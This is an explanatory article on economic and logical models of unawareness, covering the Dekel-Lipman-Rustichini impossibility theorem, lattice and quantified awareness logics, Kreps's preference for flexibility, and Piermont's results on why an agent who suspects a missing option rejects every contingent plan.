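# How learning agents behave when they may be unaware of better options

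## Being unaware of an option, and knowing that one may be

In economics, logic and computer science, unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all. It differs from uncertainty, in which a person has several possibilities in mind and does not know which is true. The standard theory of choice deals with uncertainty. Since the late 1980s, a smaller literature has developed ways to describe agents who are unaware of some possibilities, and part of it concerns agents who know that they may be.

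Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, gives the example of Hal, who will buy a new smartphone in six months. His options, meaning the things he could choose, will be the phones x, y and z. Hal may know of all three and still not know which he will like best, because that depends on prices and technical specifications he has yet to learn. A state is one complete way such matters could turn out, and Hal is uncertain about which state is the actual one. Hal may also never have heard of z. If it does not occur to him that there could be a phone he has not heard of, he is naively unaware. If he suspects that there is such a phone, he is introspectively unaware, which other writers call "awareness of unawareness" or "conscious unawareness".

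The difference matters once Hal has to commit himself. Suppose his mother, Avril, will buy the phone for him and he must give her instructions today. If Hal is only uncertain, it would be unwise to name a single phone, but he can write her a list: at these prices buy x, at those prices buy y, and so on. Such a list is a contingent plan, which is a binding commitment made now that names one option for each thing Hal might learn later. A naively unaware Hal can also write a list, and it will look complete to him. An introspectively unaware Hal cannot write one he trusts, because he suspects that under some circumstances the right choice would be a phone he cannot name. Piermont's theorems about costly delay start from this difficulty.

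Being unaware of an event is also different from thinking it will not happen. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) distinguishes the two by a person's choices. An event is null for a person if what she would get in that event does not affect her choices. If she is sure that an event will not occur, the event is null for her, but her choices still depend on what she gets if it does not occur. If she is unaware of the event, both it and its negation are null, because the distinction between them plays no part in her thinking.

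What should count as unawareness depends partly on one's purpose. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson use a broad test. A person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand immediately, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, someone who lacks a scientific concept is unaware, and so is someone who is briefly absent-minded. Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish unawareness of contingencies from unawareness of options. In their example, a conservationist must choose between releasing a moth that may eat an invasive prickly pear and having the plants pulled up by hand. She may overlook the contingency that the moth itself becomes a pest, or she may overlook an option, such as a targeted chemical control. Hal's gap is of the second kind. Steele and Stefánsson see the same puzzle in both kinds, which is that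 nobody can predict what she will become aware of, yet people do learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to be missing something.

### The 1998 impossibility theorem

Economists usually describe what an agent knows using a set of states, Ω. An event E is a set of states, such as all the states in which y costs less than x. In any state, the agent considers some states possible, and she knows E if all of those lie in E. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. A second operator, U(E), gives the set of states in which she is unaware of E. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that adding this operator is not enough to model unawareness.

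Their result surprised economists, who thought they already had a suitable model. A person who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his driveway does not know about the regulations, and he does not know that he does not know. So models in which people can be ignorant of their own ignorance looked like models of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. There are three states: a human intruder came in the night (a), a dog came (b), or nobody came (c). In state a the house dog barks, in state b the cat howls, and in both Watson infers the truth. In state c there is silence, but Watson misses its significance and still considers all three states possible.

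In c, then, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every further level. If we therefore say that he is unaware of {a} in state c, then U({a}) = {c}. But Watson never knows {c}, and since this holds in every state, he always knows that he does not know it. He therefore has some knowledge about {c} and is never unaware of it, so U({c}) is empty. Since {c} is the event that he is unaware of {a}, Watson would be unaware of the human intruder while fully aware that this is what he is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that he knows there is something he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he knows which event it is.

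They therefore ask what any acceptable operator U should satisfy. Their theorem uses four conditions, each of which has to hold for every event E:

- Plausibility, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection, KU(E) = ∅. In no state does the agent know that she is unaware of the particular event E.
- AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of her being unaware of E.
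- Necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows whatever is true in every state.

Together they imply that U(E) is empty for every E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the field, gives the proof in one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

If the agent is unaware of E in some state, then by AU introspection she is also unaware of the event that she is unaware of E. Plausibility applies to this event too, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, she never knows that she is unaware of E, so the event "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state and equals Ω. She therefore does not know Ω in that state. This contradicts necessitation, so there is no state in which she is unaware of E.

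Necessitation is a strong demand on someone with gaps in her understanding, but Dekel and colleagues show that dropping it changes little if the model keeps monotonicity, the condition that whoever knows E also knows whatever E implies. The first steps of the proof still show that an agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω. Since every event implies Ω, monotonicity then means that she knows no event at all. They also consider replacing necessitation with a weaker condition, that an agent who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Under that condition, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

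They attribute the problem to these models' use of the same states both as the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and as the agent's own descriptions. If Hal has never heard of z, the statement "z costs less than y" should be neither true nor false in the states he considers possible, but in a standard state every statement is either true or false.

The theorem has met objections. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the theorem establishes what the title of its paper claims, and distinguishes three notions of awareness, only one of which may fail to fit a standard state space. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) disputes the link between unawareness and lack of knowledge. He describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is unprofitable and hiding this by fraud. The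 investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it is not, and he does not know that he does not know. Yet he plainly has the idea of the firm's profitability in mind. This counts against the definition given in 1994 by the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, who equated unawareness with this double lack of knowledge. It counts less against plausibility, which makes the double lack only a necessary condition of unawareness. Holliday rejects plausibility as well, however, and shows that slightly weakening one key axiom is enough to avoid the impossibility.

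So the theorem rules out a particular combination of assumptions, and modellers can choose which one to drop. Under KU introspection, Hal cannot know that he is unaware of z in particular, but he can still suspect that he is unaware of something. A model of his state of mind must also allow for that suspicion.

### Knowing that there is something, without naming it

Piermont builds on the distinction that the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern drew in 1988 between implicit and explicit knowledge. An agent implicitly knows whatever is true in every state she considers possible. Each state also specifies what she is aware of there, and she explicitly knows something if she implicitly knows it and is aware of it.

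Suppose Hal considers two states possible. In one he would rank the phones z, x, y, and in the other z, y, x. He is aware only of x and y. Since z comes first in both states, he implicitly knows that it is the best phone. He does not know this explicitly, because he has never heard of z, so he cannot act on it. He does not know even implicitly whether x or y is better, because their order differs between the states. Piermont assumes that only explicit preferences can show in behaviour. He uses implicit preferences as a benchmark that describes what Hal would know if he were aware of every phone.

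If we distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge, the 1998 proof fails, because neither kind satisfies all the axioms. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) assumes that agents consider possible only states in which they are aware of the same things as in the actual state. An agent who is unaware of z is then unaware of it in every state she considers possible, so she implicitly knows that she is unaware of z, which violates KU introspection. Explicit knowledge satisfies KU introspection but violates necessitation. Hal does not explicitly know even that z either costs less than y or does not, because he would have to be aware of z to know it.

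Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to make sense of. He remarks that it would mean Isaac Newton could have known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Some writers reply that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if she became aware of the matter, but he points out that becoming aware may also change her information, so what she then knows may differ from what she knew implicitly before. He grants that his complaint is not entirely fair, because Fagin and Halpern aimed more broadly to describe agents who fail to draw all the logical consequences of what they know. The objection has some force against implicit knowledge as a description of Hal's mind, but less against Piermont's use of it, which requires only that an analyst can say what Hal is missing.

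The split does not yet provide introspection. Nobody can explicitly know "I am unaware of phone z", because the statement names z, but an agent can know "There is a phone I am unaware of", which names no phone. Logicians write statements of the second kind with a quantifier, a symbol for "there is" or "for every". For example, ∃x ¬A(x) means that there is an x of which the agent is not aware. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of things that would improve a patient's treatment and that she is unaware of, even though she cannot say what any of those things are.

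In their logic the quantifier ranges over statements. Piermont instead adopts a version developed by the economists Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung, in which it ranges over objects, because people rank and buy objects. Under his rule, an agent is aware of a statement if she is aware of every object that the statement refers to individually. The statement "z is better than y" refers individually to both z and y, but "some phone is better than y" refers individually only to y, because "some phone" doesn't pick out a particular phone. Hal can therefore be aware of the second statement, and explicitly know it, without being aware of z.

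A person in Hal's position usually thinks he may be missing something, without being certain of it. The early version of Halpern and Rêgo's logic could not represent this. Suppose phones x, y and z exist in every state, and Hal is aware of only x and y. Because his awareness is the same in all the states he considers possible, each of those states contains a phone he is unaware of, so he is certain that he is not fully aware. If he were aware of all three, he would likewise be certain that he was fully aware. Halpern and Rêgo show that under these assumptions, no model makes it true that an agent considers it possible that he is fully aware and also possible that he is not.

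The remedy is to let the set of existing things differ between states. Suppose Hal considers two states possible, one in which x and y are the only phones and another in which there is a third. He is aware of only x and y in both, so he is aware of everything in the first state but not in the second. Because he cannot tell which state he is in, he is unsure whether he is fully aware. Halpern and Rêgo let the set vary by attaching a different language to each state. Board and Chung, who spotted the problem independently, also let the set of objects vary, and Piermont follows them. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether the same things should exist in every possible world. He also notes that a fixed set would have simplified his mathematics, but he rejects it because it would exclude an agent who is aware of everything and does not know it.

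This leaves the question of what Hal has in mind when he imagines the larger world, since it cannot be z itself. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, answer it with "shadow propositions", which stand in for statements that the agent supposes exist but cannot articulate. In one of their examples, an agent is aware of a statement p and unaware of another, p′. He considers two states possible. In one, p is the only statement. In the other, there is also a shadow q, of which a second agent is aware and he is not. He thus suspects that the other agent may be aware of something he has missed, which he can represent only as q. (Decision theorists similarly use catch-all outcomes as placeholders for consequences that an agent cannot describe.) One drawback is that when the agent really is unaware of something, the actual state contains it under its own name, so he considers possible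 only a vaguer copy of the actual state and never the actual state itself. Strictly speaking, he then has beliefs about the world rather than knowledge in the sense of the older models, in which an agent always considers the actual state possible.

### Lattice models and what they could not express

Economists mostly took another approach. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) does without a formal language and replaces the single set of states with a lattice, an ordered family of state spaces that range from poor descriptions of the world to rich ones. Schipper illustrates it with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware only of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and the buyer only of a possible innovation that would add $20. States in the richest space specify both the lawsuit and the innovation. The owner considers only states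 in a poorer space that covers just the lawsuit, and the buyer considers only states in one that covers just the innovation. A fourth space covers neither, and each of them believes that the other considers only states in that space.

The formal statement of the model in Schipper's paper on preferences shows which step of the impossibility proof fails. Plausibility and both introspection axioms hold, but the negation of an event now contains only the states rich enough to express that event. "She does not know that she is unaware of E" is therefore true in every state that can express E, and neither true nor false in the poorer states. In this model, knowing that event is the same as being aware of E, so the chain that began with U(E) and used to end in the empty set now leads back to U(E) without contradiction. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) describes the models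 with several spaces as relaxing necessitation. They do so in the sense that the agent no longer knows every event that is true wherever it can be expressed, though she still knows the trivial event made up of all states in all spaces.

The lattice models naive unawareness very well, but its construction makes it hard to model an agent who knows she may be unaware of something. The event that she is unaware of something would have to combine, for every event E, the event that she is unaware of E. Under the lattice's rules, such a combination belongs to the richest space that any of its parts requires, which here is the richest space of all. An agent who is unaware of at least one event has her possible states in some poorer space, where the combined event cannot be expressed, so she can neither know it nor wonder about it. Piermont wrote in 2017 that how to bring introspection into models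 with several state spaces was an open problem, and an important one for state-space models in general.

He also mentions a warning from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that adding quantifiers does not always make introspective unawareness possible. Their model for games, which resembles Modica and Rustichini's, does not allow it even with quantifiers, because of how knowledge and awareness have to fit together in their setting.

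Logicians had closed much of the gap before 2017. Halpern and Rêgo proved that, without its quantifiers, their logic obeys exactly the same axioms as the lattice model. Their framework can therefore be read as the lattice model's logic with "there is something" added. Schipper, one of the lattice's inventors, describes the framework's structures as a kind of hybrid between the lattice and Fagin and Halpern's approach. He also reports a simpler proposal by Walker, who replaces quantifiers with fixed statements such as "agent i is aware of everything". Walker's language cannot express how many things an agent is unaware of, but it is enough for many practical examples.

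The change is smaller for standard state spaces. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* presents quantifiers over propositions as a straightforward addition for the two notions of awareness it considers suitable for them. If that is right, the difficulty comes more from the lattice than from state spaces in general. Holliday's 2024 model returns to a single space, whose members are partial descriptions of the world. His main theorem covers awareness, knowledge and belief about given events, but includes no operator for being unaware of something unspecified. If Hal thinks there may be a better phone than any he could name, the established tool for describing his belief is still a logic with quantifiers in which different things exist in different states.

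## Why agents who know all their options still wait

People who put off a decision may suspect that there is a better option than any they could name, or they may know every option and want to learn more before they choose. An observer cannot tell which is the case from the waiting alone.

Suppose x and y are the only phones on the market, and Hal knows this. He doesn't know which mobile network his town will have in six months. Two states are equally likely. In the first, the town gets a new network, so x is worth 10 to him and y is worth nothing. In the second, it keeps the old network, so x is worth nothing and y is worth 8. If Hal commits to x today, his expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If he commits to y, it is 4. If he waits until he knows the network, he will buy whichever phone works, so his expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. The price of delay, k, is the most an agent would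 pay to choose later rather than commit now. Here k = 9 − 5 = 4, even though there is nothing Hal is unaware of.

Suppose Hal can also leave his mother a contingent plan to buy x if the new network has come and y otherwise. The plan is also worth 9, because in each state she buys the phone Hal would have picked himself. Waiting adds no value beyond the plan, so k falls from 4 to 0 when the plan is available.

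This works only if somebody can carry out the plan. If Avril can't find out which network the town has, she can't follow the instructions, and k goes back to 4. Piermont makes the same point about contracts. If the conditions in a contract depend on what one party knows but could not prove in court, that party may prefer to delay even when fully aware. So plans remove the ordinary reason for waiting only when they can depend on everything the agent expects to learn.

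### When information is worth waiting for

Write p(s) for the probability of state s and u_s(a) for what option a pays in it. The two values to compare are then:

- committing now: max over a of Σ p(s) u_s(a)
- learning the state and then choosing: Σ p(s) [max over a of u_s(a)]

Leaving aside the drawbacks of delay, waiting is worth at least as much as committing now, because an agent who waits can choose the best option for the state that occurs. The two are worth the same only if a single option is best in every state that has a positive probability. If x were the better phone on both networks, Hal would pay nothing to find out which network was coming.

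News is usually less reliable than this. Suppose Hal will hear only a forecast of the network, and that it is right with probability q in either state. He can expect 9q if he buys the phone that suits the forecast and 5 if he ignores the forecast and buys x, so the forecast helps him only if q is above 5/9, or about 56%. A forecast that is right 55% of the time contains some information about the network, but he would buy x whatever the forecast was. At 80% accuracy, waiting is worth 7.2 and k is 2.2. A plan that depends on the forecast is also worth 7.2, so offering it again brings k down to 0.

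Waiting also has drawbacks. If Hal could enjoy the phone at once by committing, and waiting postponed the payoff by one period, the 9 would be worth only 9β to him, where β is the discount factor, the weight he gives to a payoff one period later. A patient person would still wait, but someone with a β below 5/9 would take x now.

How hard the commitment is to undo also matters. Suppose Hal can exchange one phone for the other at a cost r once he knows the network. If he takes x now and exchanges it if the old network stays, he can expect 5 + ½(8 − r), or 9 − r/2. The price of delay is then r/2, which is zero if exchanges are free and rises to 4 when r reaches 8, where exchanging gains him nothing.

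In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural land, and Claude Henry, writing about irreversible investment, published a general result about choosing between an option that cannot be undone and one that keeps the choice open. If an agent will learn something before she has to choose again but compares the options as though she won't, she will undervalue the one that keeps the choice open, because she leaves out what she could do with the new information. She will then take the irreversible option too often, even if she is indifferent to risk. Waiting is therefore worthwhile, even for an agent who knows all her options, when the commitment is hard to reverse, the information could change her choice, and the expected gain from changing it exceeds what she loses in the meantime.

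### Preferences over menus

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered what an observer can infer from the choices of an agent who first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later chooses one option from it. For example, someone might have to decide now which restaurant menu she will order from on a night several months away. If she already knew what she would want that night, a menu would be exactly as good as its best dish, so she would never strictly prefer the menu {x, y} to both {x} alone and {y} alone. If she does, she isn't sure what she will want.

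Kreps assumed that the agent can rank all menus consistently, and he added two axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- If adding the options in N to menu M brings no benefit, then adding them to a larger menu that contains M brings no benefit either.

Economists call the first of these a preference for flexibility. The second rules out options that become valuable only when other options are added. If Hal sees no use for y when he already has x, adding a third phone to the menu can't make him want y.

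Kreps proved that an agent with such preferences ranks menus as if by the formula

V(M) = Σ p(s) [max over x in M of u_s(x)]

where each s is a possible future taste. She acts as though she will learn her taste, pick the best thing on the menu, and weigh these best outcomes by their probabilities. With Hal's numbers, V({x}) = 5, V({y}) = 4 and V({x, y}) = 9, so the value of waiting from the earlier example is now the value of a menu.

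In the example we assumed the states, but here we derive them from the ranking. Suppose an analyst knows only that Hal ranks {x, y} above {x}, and {x} above {y}. Adding y improves {x}, so the formula must include a state in which y is better. Adding x improves {y}, so it must also include one in which x is better. Two such states are enough, and the analyst doesn't need to know about mobile networks. But he cannot recover the probabilities from the ranking. A phone worth 10 with probability ½ contributes as much to V as one worth 15 with probability ⅓, and 8 with probability ½ contributes as much as 6 with probability ⅔. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that representations of this kind cannot separate an agent's beliefs about her future tastes from the strength of those tastes.

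In 1992 Kreps also interpreted the theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies. In the standard theory, which goes back to Leonard Savage, agents rank acts, which specify an outcome for every state of the world. People who can't list all the states can't rank such acts, but they can still rank menus, because this requires only the list of options. They may want to keep both phones available in case something comes up, without being able to say what.

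Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain the reasoning in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. Someone who knows that her list of states is incomplete cares about states only because they affect how well she will do, so she can treat each way she might come to rank her options as a state. It may never have occurred to Hal that the batteries in x could catch fire, but he can imagine that for some reason he will end up preferring y. He can then reason about possible payoffs without foreseeing the events that would cause them. This works only for options he is aware of, so it would not help him with a third phone he had never heard of.

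### What lotteries add

In that 2001 paper, the economists behind the 1998 impossibility theorem dealt with a weakness in Kreps's result, which is that very different sets of states can fit the same ranking. In one of their examples, an agent choosing among menus made from three options, a, b and c, always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Here are two accounts of her possible tastes, each with three states and a weight of 1 on every state:

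| Option | Account 1: s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Account 2: t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus with one, two and three options are worth 4, 5 and 6 under Account 1, and 3, 5 and 6 under Account 2. Both accounts yield the ranking we started with, but they have no tastes in common. In Account 1, she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two options, while in Account 2 she is never indifferent. All six tastes together also fit the ranking. An analyst therefore can't tell whether she has three possible tastes in mind or six, or which ones they are.

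Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, suppose a coin flip between a and b is added to a menu with two items: option a, and a coin flip between b and c. In Account 1, the addition leaves the menu's value at 5, because in every state one of the original items is at least as good. In Account 2, the addition is the best item in state t₂ and raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. The analyst can therefore tell the accounts apart by asking whether the agent wants the extra coin flip.

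They prove that this works in general if her later tastes obey expected utility theory, so that she values a lottery at the average of what its prizes are worth to her. The set of her possible tastes is then essentially unique, and so is the way she combines them into one ranking, although the probabilities still are not. Apart from some technical conditions, their basic theorem requires only that she be indifferent to being allowed to randomise among the items on a menu. If one agent's ranking shows more uncertainty about the future than another's, she must also have more possible tastes. This comparison would make no sense if the analyst were free to use three states or six.

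The 2001 model also allows for agents who sometimes want less flexibility, such as a dieter who would rather not have cake on the menu. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that the axioms for two of the three representations were too weak and gave stronger axioms that are sufficient.

Later models go further towards recovering beliefs. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the agent's menu depends on an objective state that the analyst can also observe. The probability she assigns to each taste can vary with that state, but her enjoyment of an option, given her taste, cannot. So if flexibility is worth more to her in some objective states than in others, the analyst can attribute the difference to her beliefs. In *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, Sadowski and Krishna (2014) study an agent who chooses repeatedly, and show that her behaviour uniquely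 determines both her discount factor and the process by which her beliefs about her tastes evolve.

This work lets economists say much more exactly which tastes an agent acts as if she might have. It doesn't let them tell whether she is aware of every event that might produce those tastes.

### Why a preference for flexibility does not prove unawareness

Piermont proves in an appendix that anyone who satisfies Kreps's axioms could be fully aware. He first defines dominance between menus. Menu M dominates menu N if the agent explicitly knows today that, whatever she learns, she will then know of some item in M that is at least as good as everything in N. Hal's menu {x, y} dominates {x} and {y}, but neither {x} nor {y} dominates the other, because each is better on one of the networks. Dominance therefore leaves some menus unranked, and Hal has to rank those another way, for instance by comparing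 5 with 4.

According to Piermont's Theorem A.1, a complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies Kreps's axioms if and only if it extends the dominance relation of some agent who is aware of every option. To show that such an agent exists whenever the axioms hold, Piermont constructs her from the states in Kreps's theorem. She has all the states in mind today, will learn which one is actual before she chooses, and has in each state the tastes that Kreps's formula assigns to it. She is uncertain about her tastes, but she is aware of every option and so, in Piermont's logic, can also formulate every condition that might matter to her.

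In the other direction, he describes each menu by the best payoff it offers in each state. One menu dominates another if all its payoffs are at least as high. A ranking that respects dominance must therefore place a menu higher whenever one of these payoffs rises and none falls, and Kreps had already shown that such a ranking satisfies his axioms.

Piermont acknowledges that the theorem does not show that people who like flexibility are fully aware. A preference for larger menus may well come from a feeling that something unforeseen could happen. But suppose Hal keeps both phones available because of the networks, while a friend does so because of a vague sense that something might come up. If both rank {x, y} above {x} and {x} above {y}, we cannot tell them apart by their choices among these menus. This holds even if the friend's preference for the larger menu is very strong, since we can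 reproduce it by raising the payoffs in Hal's two states.

A contingent plan is acceptable to an agent if she knows now that waiting would never let her knowingly choose something better. Piermont also shows that, for the fully aware agent in his theorem, no other menu strictly dominates a finite menu exactly when she could form an acceptable plan by assigning its items to conditions. For Hal, {x, y} is such a menu, and the plan is "x on the new network, y on the old one". A fully aware agent can therefore have any preference for flexibility that Kreps describes, but Piermont's main theorems establish that she cannot reject every possible plan.

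He draws a consequence for economic models of learning, many of which use an agent's choices over time to infer what she expects to learn. These models often assume that for any such pattern of choices, there is a contingent plan the agent would like just as much. Under that assumption, she can only learn which of the possibilities she foresaw is true, and never discovers one that had not occurred to her.

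### Do agents foresee their subjective states?

It remains unclear what the states in these representations stand for. On one view, they describe possibilities the agent has in mind after thinking about how her tastes might change, even if she can't say which events would change them. On the other view, the modeller uses them only to summarise her choices and makes no claim about her thoughts.

Economists seldom worry about this in Savage's theory. They say that agents behave as if they had probabilities, and leave open what goes on in their heads. Dekel and colleagues think the question is harder to avoid here, because the model represents someone who cannot think of all possible events as someone who foresees all possible payoffs. If she does foresee those payoffs, it is doubtful that anything important is still unforeseen; otherwise, the model describes how she chooses but not how she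 sees the future. Dekel and colleagues decline to choose between these readings, and for clarity they mostly write of "subjective contingencies" instead of unforeseen ones.

The answer matters for contract theory. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that if all parties know which payoffs are possible, it doesn't matter that they can't describe the physical events behind them, because they can write a contract in terms of payoffs. Dekel and colleagues observe that this argument depends on people actually foreseeing the payoffs, and it does not seem to work if they merely choose as if they did.

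Other economists are readier to see unawareness in menu choice. Nehring (1999) attributes the preference for flexibility in his model to uncertainty about future preferences that reflects "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, classify the whole line of work from Kreps onwards as the study of unawareness rather than of unknown probabilities, because it drops Savage's assumption that everyone knows the complete list of states. They concede that Kreps did not make the agent's unawareness explicit in 1979, but they take her desire for flexibility to imply it.

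Theorem A.1 shows that it is not implied. The formula itself also poses a difficulty. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (2014), a later survey by the same writers, notes that surprising events cannot belong to the set of events that a person regards as possible when she chooses. But in Kreps's formula, the agent's later taste always belongs to the set she started with, so even if an event surprises her, its effect on what she wants does not. The most we can say for the unawareness reading is that dropping Savage's list of states allows for people who could not have written one.

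Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, agree that states are part of the agent's own picture of a problem, but their theory requires more from her than a ranking of menus. She chooses among small programs such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google", which are in effect contingent plans. The conditions are sentences in her language, and she may fail to notice that two of them describe the same event. Their example is a 1982 experiment on treatments for lung cancer, in which 18% of participants preferred radiation to surgery when the experimenters described the results by how many patients survived, compared with 44% when they described the same results by how many died.

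Kreps's states are undescribed labels for possible tastes. A person can rank menus without saying what would make her want one thing rather than another. But to write a plan, she has to put those conditions into words, and she may not be able to.

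## Delay that no contingent plan can replace

Piermont's main theorems distinguish waiting for news from waiting for an option one cannot name. They assume that Hal can write any contingent plan he likes. If he is aware of every phone, some plan serves him as well as waiting. If he would rather pay to wait than commit to any plan, he must think there may be a phone he is unaware of.

### Why simple rankings reveal nothing

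Let u_s(x) be what option x is worth to an agent in state s. Her true preference in s ranks x at least as high as y if u_s(x) ≥ u_s(y). She implicitly knows this preference if the inequality holds in every state she considers possible, and explicitly knows it if she is also aware of both x and y.

An analyst who sees only an agent's explicit preferences can't tell from them whether the agent is unaware of an option. Piermont's Remark 2.4 shows that any transitive ranking that places every option at least as high as itself could describe either an agent who is aware of every option or the explicit preferences of an agent who is unaware of one. This holds even if the ranking leaves many pairs unranked, so pairs of phones that Hal can't rank wouldn't show that he is unaware of an option.

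The proof uses a theorem by the economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. For any such ranking, there is a set of utility functions such that x ranks at least as high as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as much utility as y. We can treat each function as a state and suppose the agent can't rule any of them out. This gives us a fully aware agent with the original ranking. Adding an option z that she has never heard of doesn't change her ranking of the other options. So if Hal can't say whether he prefers phone x or phone y, we learn that he is uncertain about those two phones, but not whether there is a third.

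### What makes a plan acceptable

Piermont therefore turns to choices over time. Time 0 is today and time 1 is the day of the purchase. Hal doesn't lose information or forget about any phone between the two times. In each state at least one phone is best, and by time 1 Hal implicitly knows which phones exist.

Formally, a contingent plan is a finite set of conditions, Φ, together with a rule c that assigns one particular option, c(φ), to each condition φ. In every state there must be exactly one condition that Hal will explicitly know to hold at time 1, since otherwise the plan could tell Avril to buy two phones or none. Definition 4 calls a plan acceptable if

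K₀ ⋀_{φ∈Φ} [ K₁φ ⇒ ( E(c(φ)) ∧ ∀a P₁(c(φ) ≥ a) ) ]

K₀ and K₁ stand for explicit knowledge at the two times, and ⋀ means that the bracketed statement holds for every condition in the plan. E(c(φ)) means that the option named for φ exists. P₁ψ means that at time 1 Hal does not explicitly know ψ to be false. In words, Hal explicitly knows today that, whichever condition holds, the phone he named for it will be on sale and he will not know of a strictly better one.

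Under the definition, only phones that Hal will know of at time 1 can count against his plan. Even if z is the best phone on the market, it doesn't count if he still hasn't heard of it by then, because he could not have chosen it by waiting.

Now suppose Hal knows of three phones, x, y and w, and his town will get one of three networks. Phone x is worth 1 to him on the first network, y on the second and w on the third, and each is worth nothing on the other two. By time 1 he will know whether the town got the first network, but he won't be able to tell the second from the third. The plans "x on the first network, otherwise y" and "x on the first network, otherwise w" are both acceptable. The plan "y in any case" is not, because if the town gets the first network, he will know that x is strictly better.

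This example also shows a weakness in the definition. Suppose the third network is nine times as likely as the second. "Otherwise y" remains acceptable, since Hal will never know for certain that w is better. But if he waited he would buy w, which has a 90% chance of working, so he would pay to avoid being tied to y. In footnotes, Piermont describes a stricter version of acceptability for agents who weigh states by their probabilities. It requires the plan to name the option with the highest expected value given what the agent will know, which here is w. He argues that his main results hold under either version. The stricter version is the right one for asking what an agent would pay to delay, because an agent whose plan meets it has no reason to pay.

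According to Remark 3.3, the agent cannot find a plan acceptable if it mentions an object that she is unaware of, whether in a condition or as the option to choose. She would have to explicitly know the statement in Definition 4, which would contain the object's name. A stranger could write "buy z if it costs less than y", and this might be the best possible instruction, but Hal has no way to recognise it as such.

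### Full awareness guarantees an acceptable plan

According to Theorem 3.4, if there are finitely many states and the agent is aware at time 0 of every option in the model, there is a contingent plan that she finds acceptable in every state.

Piermont builds the plan by first grouping the states that Hal will be unable to tell apart at time 1. For any two groups, Hal will know some statement in one and not in the other. By combining clauses such as "I know this" and "I do not know that", he can write a condition for each group that he will know to hold there and nowhere else. For each group, he then names a phone that is best in at least one of its states. At time 1 he can't know that another phone is strictly better, because he can't rule out the state in which the named phone is best. Since he is aware of every phone today, he can write this plan and see in advance that it will work.

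The theorem would fail without the restriction to finitely many states. Suppose there were infinitely many states, with a different phone best in each, and that Hal would learn which state was actual. A plan has finitely many conditions, so it names finitely many phones. In any state whose best phone is not among them, Hal would know of a better phone than the one the plan gave him. He would therefore reject every plan, despite being aware of every phone.

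### A phone that exists in only one state

Piermont's Example 3 shows how the guarantee fails without full awareness. The only phones are x and y in state s, but there is also a phone z in the other possible state, s′. Phone x is worth 0, y is worth 1 and z is worth 2, regardless of the state. Today Hal has heard only of x and y and can't tell which state he is in. By time 1 he will know, and if it is s′, he will also have heard of z.

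A plan has to specify what Avril buys in s′. If she is to buy x or y, Hal can see today that he might later know of something better, so the plan is unacceptable. If she is to buy z, the plan is unacceptable by Remark 3.3. Nothing else is available, so he rejects every plan. The problem is that Hal can't say which phone to buy in s′, even though he can describe that condition as the case in which there is a phone better than both x and y.

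Now suppose the actual state is s. Hal has heard of every phone there is, but he still rejects every plan because he doesn't know his list is complete. Suspecting that an option is missing is therefore enough to make him want to wait.

Theorem 3.6 establishes that such a suspicion is also necessary. If there are finitely many states and the agent finds every contingent plan unacceptable, then

K₀P₀(∃a ¬A₀E(a))

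where A₀ stands for awareness at time 0. She explicitly knows it to be possible that something exists of which she is unaware. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Hal rejects every plan but is sure that he is missing nothing. Then he has heard of every phone that exists in any state he considers possible. But in that case he could construct the plan from Theorem 3.4 for those states, and he would find it acceptable.

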